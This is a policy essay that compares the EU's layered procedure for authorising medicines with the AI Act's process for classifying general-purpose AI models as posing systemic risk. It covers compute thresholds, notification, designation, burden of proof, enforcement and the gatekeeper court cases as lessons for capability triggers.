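# EU medicines authorisation as a model for layered decisions on AI capabilities

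## How the EU authorises medicines and how it classifies powerful AI models

The centralised procedure lets a company apply once for permission to sell a medicine throughout the European Union. It has three layers. National medicines regulators assess the evidence, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommends granting or refusing permission, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the binding decision. The procedure has run since 1995. The great majority of new, innovative medicines now reach the EU market through it, according to EMA's public guide, *Authorisation of medicines*.

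Since 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. One chapter allows the Commission to find that an AI model presents "systemic risk", which places extra duties on the company behind the model. As with medicines, some people advise and others decide. A layered determination is a finding that several bodies reach in stages. Any rule of the form "when AI can do this, stop" needs some version of one, because somebody has to establish that AI can now do it. The EU has been making such findings about medicines for thirty years but has barely begun to make them about AI models.

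### From application to decision

A company with a new cancer medicine applies to EMA, where two members of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur, lead the assessment. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, their two teams assess the evidence independently and write separate reports, other committee members and peer reviewers comment, and the committee merges the results into one report with a list of questions for the company. The official clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company prepares its answers. Most applications go through a second, shorter round of questions. The CHMP then adopts its opinion, a formal recommendation for or against authorisation, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority. EMA passes the opinion to the Commission, which drafts a decision, puts it to a vote in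 a Standing Committee of member state representatives, and adopts the final version. Authorisation allows the company to sell the medicine in every EU country and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The scientific assessment usually takes about a year, and the Commission's decision follows within 67 days of the opinion.

EMA does not authorise medicines itself. According to *Improving access to quality medicines in East Africa*, a study of what a regional scheme there could learn from the EU, the Commission looks after the legal basis, EMA coordinates the assessment of new medicines, and the national agencies carry out the scientific work whichever route an application takes.

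The compulsory cases stand in an annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2019 consolidation). They are:

- products of certain biotechnological processes, such as recombinant DNA and monoclonal antibody methods
- advanced therapies, which means gene therapies, cell therapies and engineered tissues
- orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases
- medicines with a new active substance against AIDS, cancer, neurodegenerative disorders, diabetes, autoimmune diseases or viral diseases

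A company may also choose the central route for other new active substances, or for a medicine that is a significant innovation. National regulators handle most generics and most non-prescription medicines. According to *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*, the two main routes through national authorities receive more applications than the central one. EU authorisation determines only whether a company may sell a medicine, and each country still decides whether to pay for it.

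### What the procedure replaced

European countries' medicines laws initially differed widely. West Germany had no medicines act until 1961, according to *Towards a Unified European View of Clinical Evidence*. In 1965 the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, set common criteria requiring a medicine to show quality, safety and efficacy. In 1975, according to PharmTech's *Collaboration and Innovation in European Medicine Regulation*, it added a system under which one country could accept another's authorisation, and a committee that gave an opinion when countries disagreed. A directive of December 1986 introduced "concertation" for high-technology medicines. National authorities had to consult one another before deciding on such a product, with the aim of reaching the same decision, but each still made its own.

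No national authority had to accept another's review, and the trade outlet PMLive reports that many preferred to do their own. As a result, several authorities reviewed the same medicine at the same time.

The centralised procedure grew out of that experience. In *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2309/93* (1993), the Council of the European Communities wrote that the 1986 directive had shown a central authorisation to be necessary. It gave no figures on how often national decisions had diverged, so the recitals are better evidence of what governments had come to believe than of how badly concertation worked. For the medicines it covered, the regulation introduced a single scientific evaluation and a single decision, valid throughout the Community. That decision had to be based on quality, safety and efficacy, "to the exclusion of economic or other considerations". EMA opened on 26 January 1995,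 according to the European University Institute's archive entry *European Medicines Agency*, and the procedure came into operation the same year.

Ministers also deliberately limited the obligation to certain medicines at first, and promised to review its scope within six years. The 2004 regulation made the route compulsory for further diseases, with autoimmune and viral diseases following only in May 2008. The central system gained its wide remit gradually, which matters to anyone who hopes to set up an equivalent for AI all at once.

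### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products in a particular use. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four levels of risk for these systems, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with minimal or no risk. A tool that sorts job applications is a system, while the trained network it runs on is a model. Another firm may have built that model, and it may also run many other products. The Act has a separate chapter for models.

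Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

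The same article defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model.

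High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative, so it covers whichever models lead the field at a given time. It does not list capabilities that a model must not have. If every model in the field became dangerous, the definition would still cover only the most advanced ones.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter the class. A model belongs there automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation. The Commission can also designate a model, which means deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from a panel of independent scientific experts.

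The duties come in two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and the hardware it runs on, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. None of these duties requires providers to get anyone's consent before release.

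### Permission before sale, duties after it

The two systems differ most in what happens before a decision is made. A company may not sell a new medicine until it is authorised, whereas a provider may release a general-purpose AI model without asking permission. A designation can therefore add duties to a model that millions of people already use. Some proposals would close this gap by copying drug approval outright for AI, but the AI Act does not.

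The burden of proof differs accordingly. EU law requires the Commission to refuse a medicine if the applicant has not "properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy, and a refusal bans the medicine from the whole EU market. Doubt therefore keeps a medicine off the market, whereas doubt about whether to designate an AI model leaves the provider's obligations unchanged. Delay also harms different people. A slow medicines committee makes patients wait, sometimes for a long time, but the product stays off the shelves in the meantime. People use an AI model, and other firms build on it, while its designation is being decided.

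Both systems have exceptions. Patients in clinical trials take medicines before they are authorised, though the developer must first apply to the national authorities of the countries concerned. The AI Act contains a stronger tool than designation. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but designation does not trigger such a request.

Medicines law also has a review procedure for products already on sale. A member state or the Commission can ask EMA to review a medicine, usually over a safety concern, and the authorities can restrict or suspend it if it proves less safe than they had thought. In one respect, this review resembles a rule that would halt an AI model in use more closely than first authorisation does, because the product is already in use and the case against it has to come from somewhere other than the seller's application.

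### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is an agreed level of AI capability that brings restrictions or a halt into effect once it is declared to have been reached. For example, governments might agree that training of larger models pauses once any model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Designation under the AI Act is milder. Its standard changes as the field advances, and it brings requirements for testing, reporting and security.

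Even a well-drafted trigger needs some body to declare that it has been met, because test results depend on which tasks the testers set, which tools they give the model, how hard they work to draw out its best performance, and how many failures they forgive. Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree. The developer usually knows most about the model and stands to lose most from a positive finding, while its competitors may stand to gain from one. Unless some body has the authority to settle the matter, any party with a reason to carry on can claim that the model has not quite reached the threshold. The restrictions also need a clear start date, which they would lack if laboratories were left to dispute the results.

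A numerical trigger, such as an amount of computation, avoids most disputes over measurement, though someone must still use judgement to set the number. The AI Act has such a trigger, but exceeding it only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission must amend the thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

The history of medicines authorisation suggests that countries may need to agree on who applies a standard as well as on the standard itself. By 1993 European countries had shared the same three criteria for almost three decades, and the Council of the European Communities described them as extensively harmonised. The countries also had a joint committee and, for high-technology products, a duty to consult. Ministers still concluded that they needed a single authorisation.

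One weakness of the analogy is that the Council could create that authority through a law binding all its members, while no comparable body can legislate for the United States and China.

### The law in December 2026

Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 still governs the medicines procedure. The European Parliament approved its successor, Regulation (EU) 2026/2648, on 25 November 2026, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 3 December. The new regulation enters into force on 23 December, and most of it applies from December 2028, as the paediatric research network EPTRI explains in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

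A few provisions start immediately, including regulatory sandboxes (controlled settings for testing novel products) and measures against medicine shortages, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026). The changes to the ordinary procedure come later. The main ones are a shorter deadline for the scientific assessment and a cut in the number of EMA committees for human medicines from five to two.

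The compulsory route also widens again under the text in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026). Nearly every medicine with a new active substance must take it, whatever disease it treats, and so must priority antimicrobials. If a company submits its application before the new rules apply, the Commission still decides on it under the old regulation.

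Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

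## Opening a case: applications, notifications and expert alerts

EMA opens a case on a new medicine only when a company applies because it wants to sell the medicine in Europe. AI providers have no similar reason to come forward, since they do not need a finding of systemic risk to do business and most would presumably prefer to avoid one. The AI Act therefore requires them to report certain models, and it also lets the Commission open a case without their help.

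### What a drug company files

The applicant can be a person or a company, but it must have a permanent legal base in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The European Medicines Agency's *Pre-authorisation guidance* requires it to send proof of this that is no more than six months old. The authorisation holder is legally responsible for the medicine, and the authorisation does not protect it from civil or criminal liability.

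A full application contains the results of pharmaceutical tests, pre-clinical tests of pharmacology and toxicity, and clinical trials. An annex to the medicines directive lists what each part must cover. The company must explain why it left out any required study, and EMA warns that writing only "Not Applicable" is not enough. A good reason might be that experts expect another animal test to add nothing, or that doctors have used the substance for long enough to answer the question. A company that cannot supply comprehensive data can ask for a conditional authorisation or an authorisation under exceptional circumstances. Makers of generics need not repeat the trials if they show that their product is equivalent to a medicine authorised at least eight years earlier.

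Companies usually contact EMA before they submit an application. Before starting an expensive trial, a company can ask EMA for scientific advice on whether its planned study would answer the questions the assessors are likely to raise. EMA's Innovation Task Force also holds early briefing meetings on technologies so new that the agency has no established experience of them.

EMA charges fees for scientific advice and for assessing applications. Firms that have fewer than 250 employees and stay under a financial ceiling get 90% off scientific advice and can defer the application fee. If a small firm took the advice into account and its application still fails, EMA may waive the application fee. These concessions encourage small firms to ask for advice early, which also means the committee receives fewer applications that have no chance of approval.

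### Why the company carries the burden of proof

In medicines law, doubt counts against the applicant. If EMA instead had to prove a medicine unsafe to keep it off the market, it would need to run its own trials of a product it did not invent and does not know how to make. The company already has the data, can generate more, and will earn the profits if the medicine is approved. It is also the only party that can decide to stop and go back to the laboratory.

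The rule has a drawback, since most of the evidence comes from a party with a financial interest in the result. EU medicines regulators accept this and focus on checking the evidence. They can do so because an applicant that withholds something the assessors want risks a refusal.

### The number that shifts the burden for AI

Article 51 of the AI Act leaves the measurement of high-impact capabilities to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". In July 2025 the European Commission had not yet specified those tools. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) left them to later legislation under powers the Act gives the Commission.

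Until then, the main trigger is a legal presumption that applies once training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The July 2026 text, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, still has the same figure.

A provider can estimate training computation in advance, without testing anything, but the Commission concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The threshold shifts the burden of proof from the Commission, which must show that a model below it belongs in the class, to the provider, which must show that a model above it does not. Above the threshold, doubt counts against the provider much as it does against a drug company.

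### Notification

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" once its model meets the condition, or once the provider knows that it will. Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve the computers beforehand, so the Commission expects providers to estimate the total training compute before the main run begins and to notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below it, they must keep monitoring the total during and after training.

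In the notification, providers must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. They submit the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure document platform. It may describe a model that does not yet exist, so the file opens early and contains little, whereas a medicines dossier arrives after years of trials and describes a finished product.

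### Two invented models near the threshold

For some large language models of the usual design, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when a token passes forward through the network, and about four more when the correction passes back.

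Take two imaginary models of the same size, Heron and Wren. Heron's developer trains it on somewhat more text.

| | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Estimated operations | 1.08 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Range with a 30% margin | 7.6 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Over the threshold? | Yes | No |

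The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, and with that margin of error either model could be on the other side of the threshold. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but a developer close to the threshold still has some room to choose the ones that suit it.

A provider can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip in one of its examples, training Heron on 10,000 of these chips would take about 25 days.

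The formula covers only the main training run, but the legal total includes more. Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, if the data is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety testing does not count, nor do failed experiments that informed the researchers but did not contribute to the model's capabilities.

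These rules could apply to Wren after all. Suppose its developer uses the model to generate 3 trillion tokens of practice material, keeps the best 1 trillion and trains on them. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so this step adds 2 × 100 billion × 3 trillion, or 6 × 10^23 operations. Training on the selected material adds another 6 × 10^23. This brings Wren's total to 1.02 × 10^25, and its provider has two weeks to notify from the moment it could foresee reaching that total.

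By the Commission's rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations for Heron. The modified model would then also count as having high-impact capabilities, and the company would have to notify. In 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications were yet that large.

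### Contesting the classification

Under Article 52, Heron's provider may submit arguments with its notification to try to show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The natural argument is that Heron is not among the most advanced models. The provider would support this with benchmark results or, before training is finished, with forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to the model's capability, such as its architecture, its training methods and the tools it will use.

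Heron has a better chance than most, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when judging such arguments, and Heron exceeds it by 8%. Such providers' chances may also improve over time. The longer the threshold stays the same while the leading models improve, the more models will meet the presumption despite being far behind the leaders.

A provider may not escape the class by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing them. It is sensible for anyone designing a capability trigger to separate whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen from whether its filters would stop the novice, because filters can fail and people who obtain a copy of the model may be able to remove them.

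If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision, so that the provider can see the file and reply. The Commission gives reasons for its final decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Article 52 sets no deadline for the final decision. Presenting arguments does not suspend the duties, so Heron's provider has to comply with them while it waits.

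A rejection confirms that those duties have applied since the model met the condition. An acceptance ends them on the day the provider hears of it. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse the acceptance.

### Designation and expert alerts

Suppose Wren's developer never adds the practice material, so the model stays below the threshold. Nobody then has to notify the Commission. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models still apply, because the Commission takes them to start at around 10^23 operations for a model that generates language. The additional duties apply only if the Commission designates Wren.

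It might have good reason to. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the guidelines don't count the larger model's training computation toward the smaller model's total. A distilled Wren could perform close to the best models while its official total stayed below 10^25, so a rule based on computation alone would not cover it.

The Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act whether it acts on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. Prighter's *Annex XIII* first lists the number of parameters, the quality or quantity of the data, and the computation used for training, or proxies for that computation such as cost, time or energy. It then lists the kinds of input and output the model can handle. The recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of the Act, also mentions the number of business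 and private users, the model's autonomy, how far it can scale and the tools it can access.

The recital calls for an overall assessment but doesn't weight the criteria or set a pass mark. Impact alone can be enough, so a mediocre model could qualify if half of Europe's businesses relied on it. Such breadth is useful in a law meant to cover risks nobody has thought of yet. A trigger that halts a model would need a much tighter test, because a provider facing a halt would dispute every criterion, and the Annex gives no rule for deciding which one prevails.

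The alert is meant to catch models that the authorities have overlooked. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the system should ensure that the AI Office learns from the panel about models that may belong in the class, in addition to doing its own monitoring. An alert does not oblige the Commission to designate a model, but it allows people with no product to sell to start a case, which the medicines procedure does not allow for a first authorisation.

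The Commission can also designate a model if its provider failed to give a required notification, and may fine the provider. The provider's duties then run from the moment the model met the condition for notification, whereas for a model designated under Annex XIII they start when the provider learns of the decision.

The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months, and again six months after each decision to keep the designation. Its reasons must be objective, detailed and new since the last decision. The most obvious reason is that other models have improved. Under a relative standard, the designation can be lifted if a model that matched the best in January is ordinary by the following winter. A trigger tied to a fixed danger would have to treat the same request differently, because progress by rivals does not make a model worse at designing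 pathogens.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By early December 2026 there was no sign of such a list, and no designation decision was publicly known, although the Commission has been able to take such decisions since August 2025. The Commission may still have been active. Leading models tend to exceed 10^25 operations by a wide margin, and their providers can enter the class by notifying, without a designation decision. According to the European Commission's AI Service Desk, the AI Office has been receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them since 2025. But no publicly known decision has tested the contested part of the law, in which the Commission would have to argue that a model below the threshold is as capable as the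 leaders.

### Who gains from delay

A drug company earns nothing from a new medicine until the Commission authorises it, and its patents are running out in the meantime, so it has every reason to answer the committee's questions quickly and fully. Delay has the opposite effect on an AI provider whose model is already on sale, because the provider keeps earning money while a decision on new restrictions is pending. If the restriction were a halt, each month of argument would bring another month's revenue, and perhaps another month's lead over competitors.

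AI providers could also distort the evidence in the opposite direction from drug companies. A drug company needs a favourable trial result to make its product look good, whereas a provider contesting its model's classification wants the model to look weak and can achieve that with a half-hearted test. An assessor who sees only the scores may have trouble telling whether the model is weak or was poorly tested.

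The AI Act seems to address part of the problem. Above the threshold, a provider gains little by delaying, because the duties apply while it argues its case. Below the threshold, a model has no extra duties until the Commission decides, so a provider that answers slowly stays free of them for longer. In these cases the Commission has to prove something about the model's capability, and the provider holds most of the evidence.

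The Commission can try to compel the provider to supply that evidence. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. It can fine a provider for incorrect answers, and it can also punish a refusal to answer, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the provider never ran the relevant test, the Commission can run its own evaluations.

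How much this changes the calculation depends on what is at stake. Fines are capped at 3% of worldwide turnover, so a provider with annual revenue of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. That is a lot to risk to avoid some paperwork and testing, but it may be less than the company would lose by switching off its most profitable model for six months. Capacity also matters, because staff have to read the answers and run the tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026.

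### The first information requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's new powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about the duties specific to those models.

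The requests followed several widely reported hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The formal letters also marked a change in approach. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, describes the supervision up to then as very cooperative. The AI Office has said that it still regards technical dialogue with providers as its first tool of choice. It has also opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for firms that build products on these models. Those channels could matter more than the formal letters if a provider is hiding something, because an engineer who has seen the real test results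 can report problems that the Commission may not know to ask about.

The August requests are a fairly weak test of the delay problem. They show that the Commission will demand evidence from the whole industry at once, soon after it gains the power to do so. But the Commission mainly asked companies how they were meeting duties that already applied. None of those companies was known to be facing a designation, let alone a halt, so replying honestly and on time carried little risk for them.

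### The gatekeeper cases

The EU has already tried a numerical presumption against unwilling companies in another field. The Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the large online platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets three tests for three years running, though it can rebut the presumption. Its platform must have more than 45 million end users and more than 10,000 business users, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The company must also have either €7.5 billion of revenue in Europe or a market value of €75 billion.

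ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, met the financial test only through its market value. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, it was the only gatekeeper to fall short on European revenue. The Commission rejected its objections and designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September 2023. ByteDance sued in November and asked the judges to suspend its duties while they considered the case.

The General Court refused ByteDance's request on 9 February 2024, as *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) records, and dismissed the whole action on 17 July. ByteDance had argued that most of its market value came from China and that it earned little in the EU. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that this did not "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

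The appeal is about what that word requires. At a hearing in May 2026, ByteDance told the Court of Justice that it only had to cast doubt on its gatekeeper status, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). Its lawyer argued that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users might still depend on TikTok (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*).

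In a non-binding opinion to the court on 15 October, Advocate General Biondi recommended dismissing the appeal on the points he had been asked to consider. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) sets out his reasoning. A company must submit all its evidence with the notification, and its arguments must show with a "high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. If they do, the Commission must open a market investigation before it can reject them.

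Schrepel, a competition lawyer, criticises the gatekeeper rules because he thinks they let the Commission reach the same results as in an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case with less proof, though he accepts that the law was designed this way. In an ordinary case, the authority has to prove its case, and the company can bring new evidence even in court. Under the gatekeeper rules, as the Advocate General reads them, the burden of proof is on the company, which cannot bring new evidence in court.

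The outcome matters for AI because the two laws are very similar. In its AI guidelines, the Commission says it will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, almost the same wording as the gatekeeper test. The AI Act itself looks stricter, since the provider has to "demonstrate" that its model does not present systemic risks. Article 52 also has no equivalent of a market investigation when the arguments are strong, so the Commission simply accepts or rejects them. A ruling for ByteDance would give AI providers an argument for a lighter standard, but it would not settle the matter because the wording of the laws differs.

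The analogy is weaker when it comes to establishing the facts, because AI companies can dispute the measurement itself. ByteDance could dispute what its market value meant, but could hardly dispute the figure. Two good-faith estimates of Wren's training computation could fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and its capabilities would be even harder to agree on.

The case is encouraging for regulators concerned about delay. ByteDance was still fighting its designation three years later, but this did not postpone its duties because the judges had refused to suspend them. The same rule can hurt a company that turns out to be right. In June 2026 the General Court annulled the gatekeeper designation of Facebook Marketplace, Meta's platform for classified advertisements. By then the victory had little practical value because the Commission had already withdrawn the designation a year earlier,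 as Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) explained.

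## Assessment by national regulators acting for the whole EU

EMA had 1,035 staff at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). But most of the people who assess a company's trial data work for national regulators, such as Sweden's Medical Products Agency.

These assessors work for the whole EU but draw a national salary, which could give them conflicting loyalties. Under EU law, governments must not give committee members instructions that conflict with their tasks, and each national authority must monitor the scientific level and independence of its assessors' work.

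### How EMA picks the two assessors

The 2004 regulation requires the committee to appoint one rapporteur and allows it to add a co-rapporteur. In practice, every full application gets both, from different national delegations. The rules are in EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025).

The process begins about seven months before the application, when the company tells EMA what it plans to submit. Committee members volunteer for the job, and the committee's chair chooses among them and their proposed teams. The chair considers each team's scientific competence, its experience with similar dossiers, its record of delivering on time and the quality controls at its home agency. If two teams look equally good, the chair favours the one that would spread the work more evenly among countries.

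Under the centralised procedure, EMA does not consider companies' preferences about which national agency leads the assessment, according to its *European Medicines Agency pre-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026). A national agency therefore can't attract applications by gaining a reputation for leniency. On the decentralised route, which most generics take, the company itself asks a particular country to lead.

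The chair also tries to keep advisers and assessors apart. An expert who has told a company that its planned trial was sound may later find it awkward to call the same trial inadequate. Since February 2025, neither rapporteur should, in principle, have coordinated EMA's scientific advice on the product. EMA allows an exception for only one of the two, when nobody else has comparable expertise. It introduced the rule after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, inquired into its dealings with companies before they apply.

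When EMA reviews medicines already on sale, it also avoids, where possible, rapporteurs from countries that have already taken a negative decision on the medicine over the same issue or are in court over it. This matters for AI because a government that has publicly called a model dangerous or safe has a position to defend.

### From two reports to one list of questions

The two teams assess the same dossier and write their reports independently. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Because the teams read the same evidence and follow the same guidelines, the true figure is probably between 4% and 20%. It would be closer to 20% if the second team read the first team's report before forming its own view.

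Meanwhile, two members of EMA's safety committee assess the company's plan for managing the medicine's risks after launch. One comes from the same delegation as the main rapporteur, and the other may come from a third country.

All members of both committees receive the finished reports and draft questions for the company. Peer reviewers from the CHMP examine how the two teams did their assessments and whether the scientific argument is sound. The teams, the reviewers and the other members then discuss their comments at a meeting, which EMA calls a key point in the evaluation. The meeting results in a single report, which the full committee discusses, amends and adopts with a list of questions by day 120 of the official clock.

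A second team can also stop a poor objection from delaying a good medicine. If only one team raises a problem in its report, the other can explain why it was not worried, and the committee can drop the question before the company spends months answering it.

Assessors cannot tell from a dossier whether a laboratory kept its samples at the right temperature. The rapporteurs can therefore recommend inspecting a factory, a trial site or the company's system for monitoring side effects. If the committee agrees, national inspectors carry out the inspection, anywhere in the world. In 2025, authorities in the European Economic Area issued 2,436 certificates of good manufacturing practice, 433 of them for sites outside the area, and 17 statements of non-compliance. These totals include the authorities' national programmes. EMA is also running a pilot on raw trial data, which would let assessors check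 a company's analysis more systematically.

Generics usually get one rapporteur, and so one assessment team instead of two. In March 2025 EMA began a two-year pilot that also uses a single rapporteur for the less complex biosimilars, which are near-copies of biological medicines. According to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*, the pilot aims to make the best use of the network's expertise without lowering the quality of the assessment. No results are known yet.

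### Who pays the national teams

The company pays EMA, and EMA passes part of the money to the national authorities that did the work. If a team includes experts from several countries, their agencies share the fee. EMA paid national authorities €177.1 million in 2024, according to EMA's *Annual Report 2024*, and €234.7 million in 2025, when a new fee regulation took effect. The 2025 payments equalled 39% of EMA's budget.

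Initial authorisations of new medicines brought the national authorities only about €19.3 million of this money in 2024, or 11% of the total. Major changes to medicines already on the market brought in €56.8 million, and annual fees another €44.3 million. Steady work on existing medicines thus helps to keep expert teams in place to assess new ones.

EMA depends heavily on fees. It got 91.4% of its 2025 income from evaluating medicines and other business activities, and 8.3% from the EU budget. Regulators funded by an industry might hesitate to upset it. The procedure reduces this risk because the company can't choose its assessors, and because EMA charges for an application once it has found the file valid, before anyone knows the outcome. A national agency that recommends refusal therefore keeps both the fee and its chance of leading the company's next application.

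A national agency still depends on the volume of assessments it wins, because it has to hire specialists before it can compete and then needs enough assessments to pay them. EMA described the sustainability of the network as a key priority in 2025.

### What the EU gains, and what Brexit cost it

The arrangement lets EMA draw on more than 5,000 experts across Europe without employing them. EMA strongly encourages multinational assessment teams, which allow a small country with one outstanding specialist in a rare disease to contribute even if it could never staff a whole team.

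It also gives governments a reason to trust the result. Authorities once repeated each other's reviews, but now their own staff comment on every assessment and lead some of them, which makes the result harder to dismiss as foreign.

The work is nonetheless unevenly spread. EMA's map of appointments for initial applications in 2024 covers 26 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area. Some countries have only one or two entries, including experts they lent to other countries' teams, while others have more than a dozen. The selection rules probably add to the imbalance. The chair considers experience first and uses fair sharing of the work only to break a tie, so an agency that has led many assessments is well placed to win the next one. This is sensible for any single medicine, but over the years it leaves the EU dependent on a limited number of agencies.

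When the UK left the EU, its regulator could no longer lead assessments for the EU. The trade article *Brexit* reports that EMA had to find new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs for about 370 authorised human and veterinary medicines. The new teams had to take over responsibility for products that British assessors knew well.

EMA had time to prepare. It planned to tell the companies about their new rapporteurs by the end of April 2018, almost a year before the expected withdrawal date. But it also had to move from London to Amsterdam, and it stopped publishing the clinical data behind new medicines at the end of 2018 to free up resources. The pandemic prolonged the interruption. Publication for medicines unrelated to COVID-19 resumed only in 2023, so outside researchers had less chance to check the assessors' work for about five years.

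### The AI Office does the assessing itself

Unlike EU medicines law, the AI Act does not have one country's experts lead the assessment of a general-purpose model on behalf of the others. National regulators supervise many finished AI systems, but Article 88 reserves supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission, which entrusts it to the AI Office.

The office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, and a lead scientific adviser supports the office. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

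Thirty-six people may be enough for routine supervision, because only a few companies train the most advanced AI models. EMA, by comparison, received 105 applications for human medicines in 2025, according to its *Key figures in 2025*. A disputed finding on one of these AI models would be much harder to handle, because the unit might need specialists in biology, hacking and machine learning at once, and it has no second team in another country to challenge its conclusions.

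The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, calls for independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, but providers find and engage the evaluators themselves. This gives them a choice of assessor that drug companies don't have, and they have a reason to prefer an evaluator who causes little trouble.

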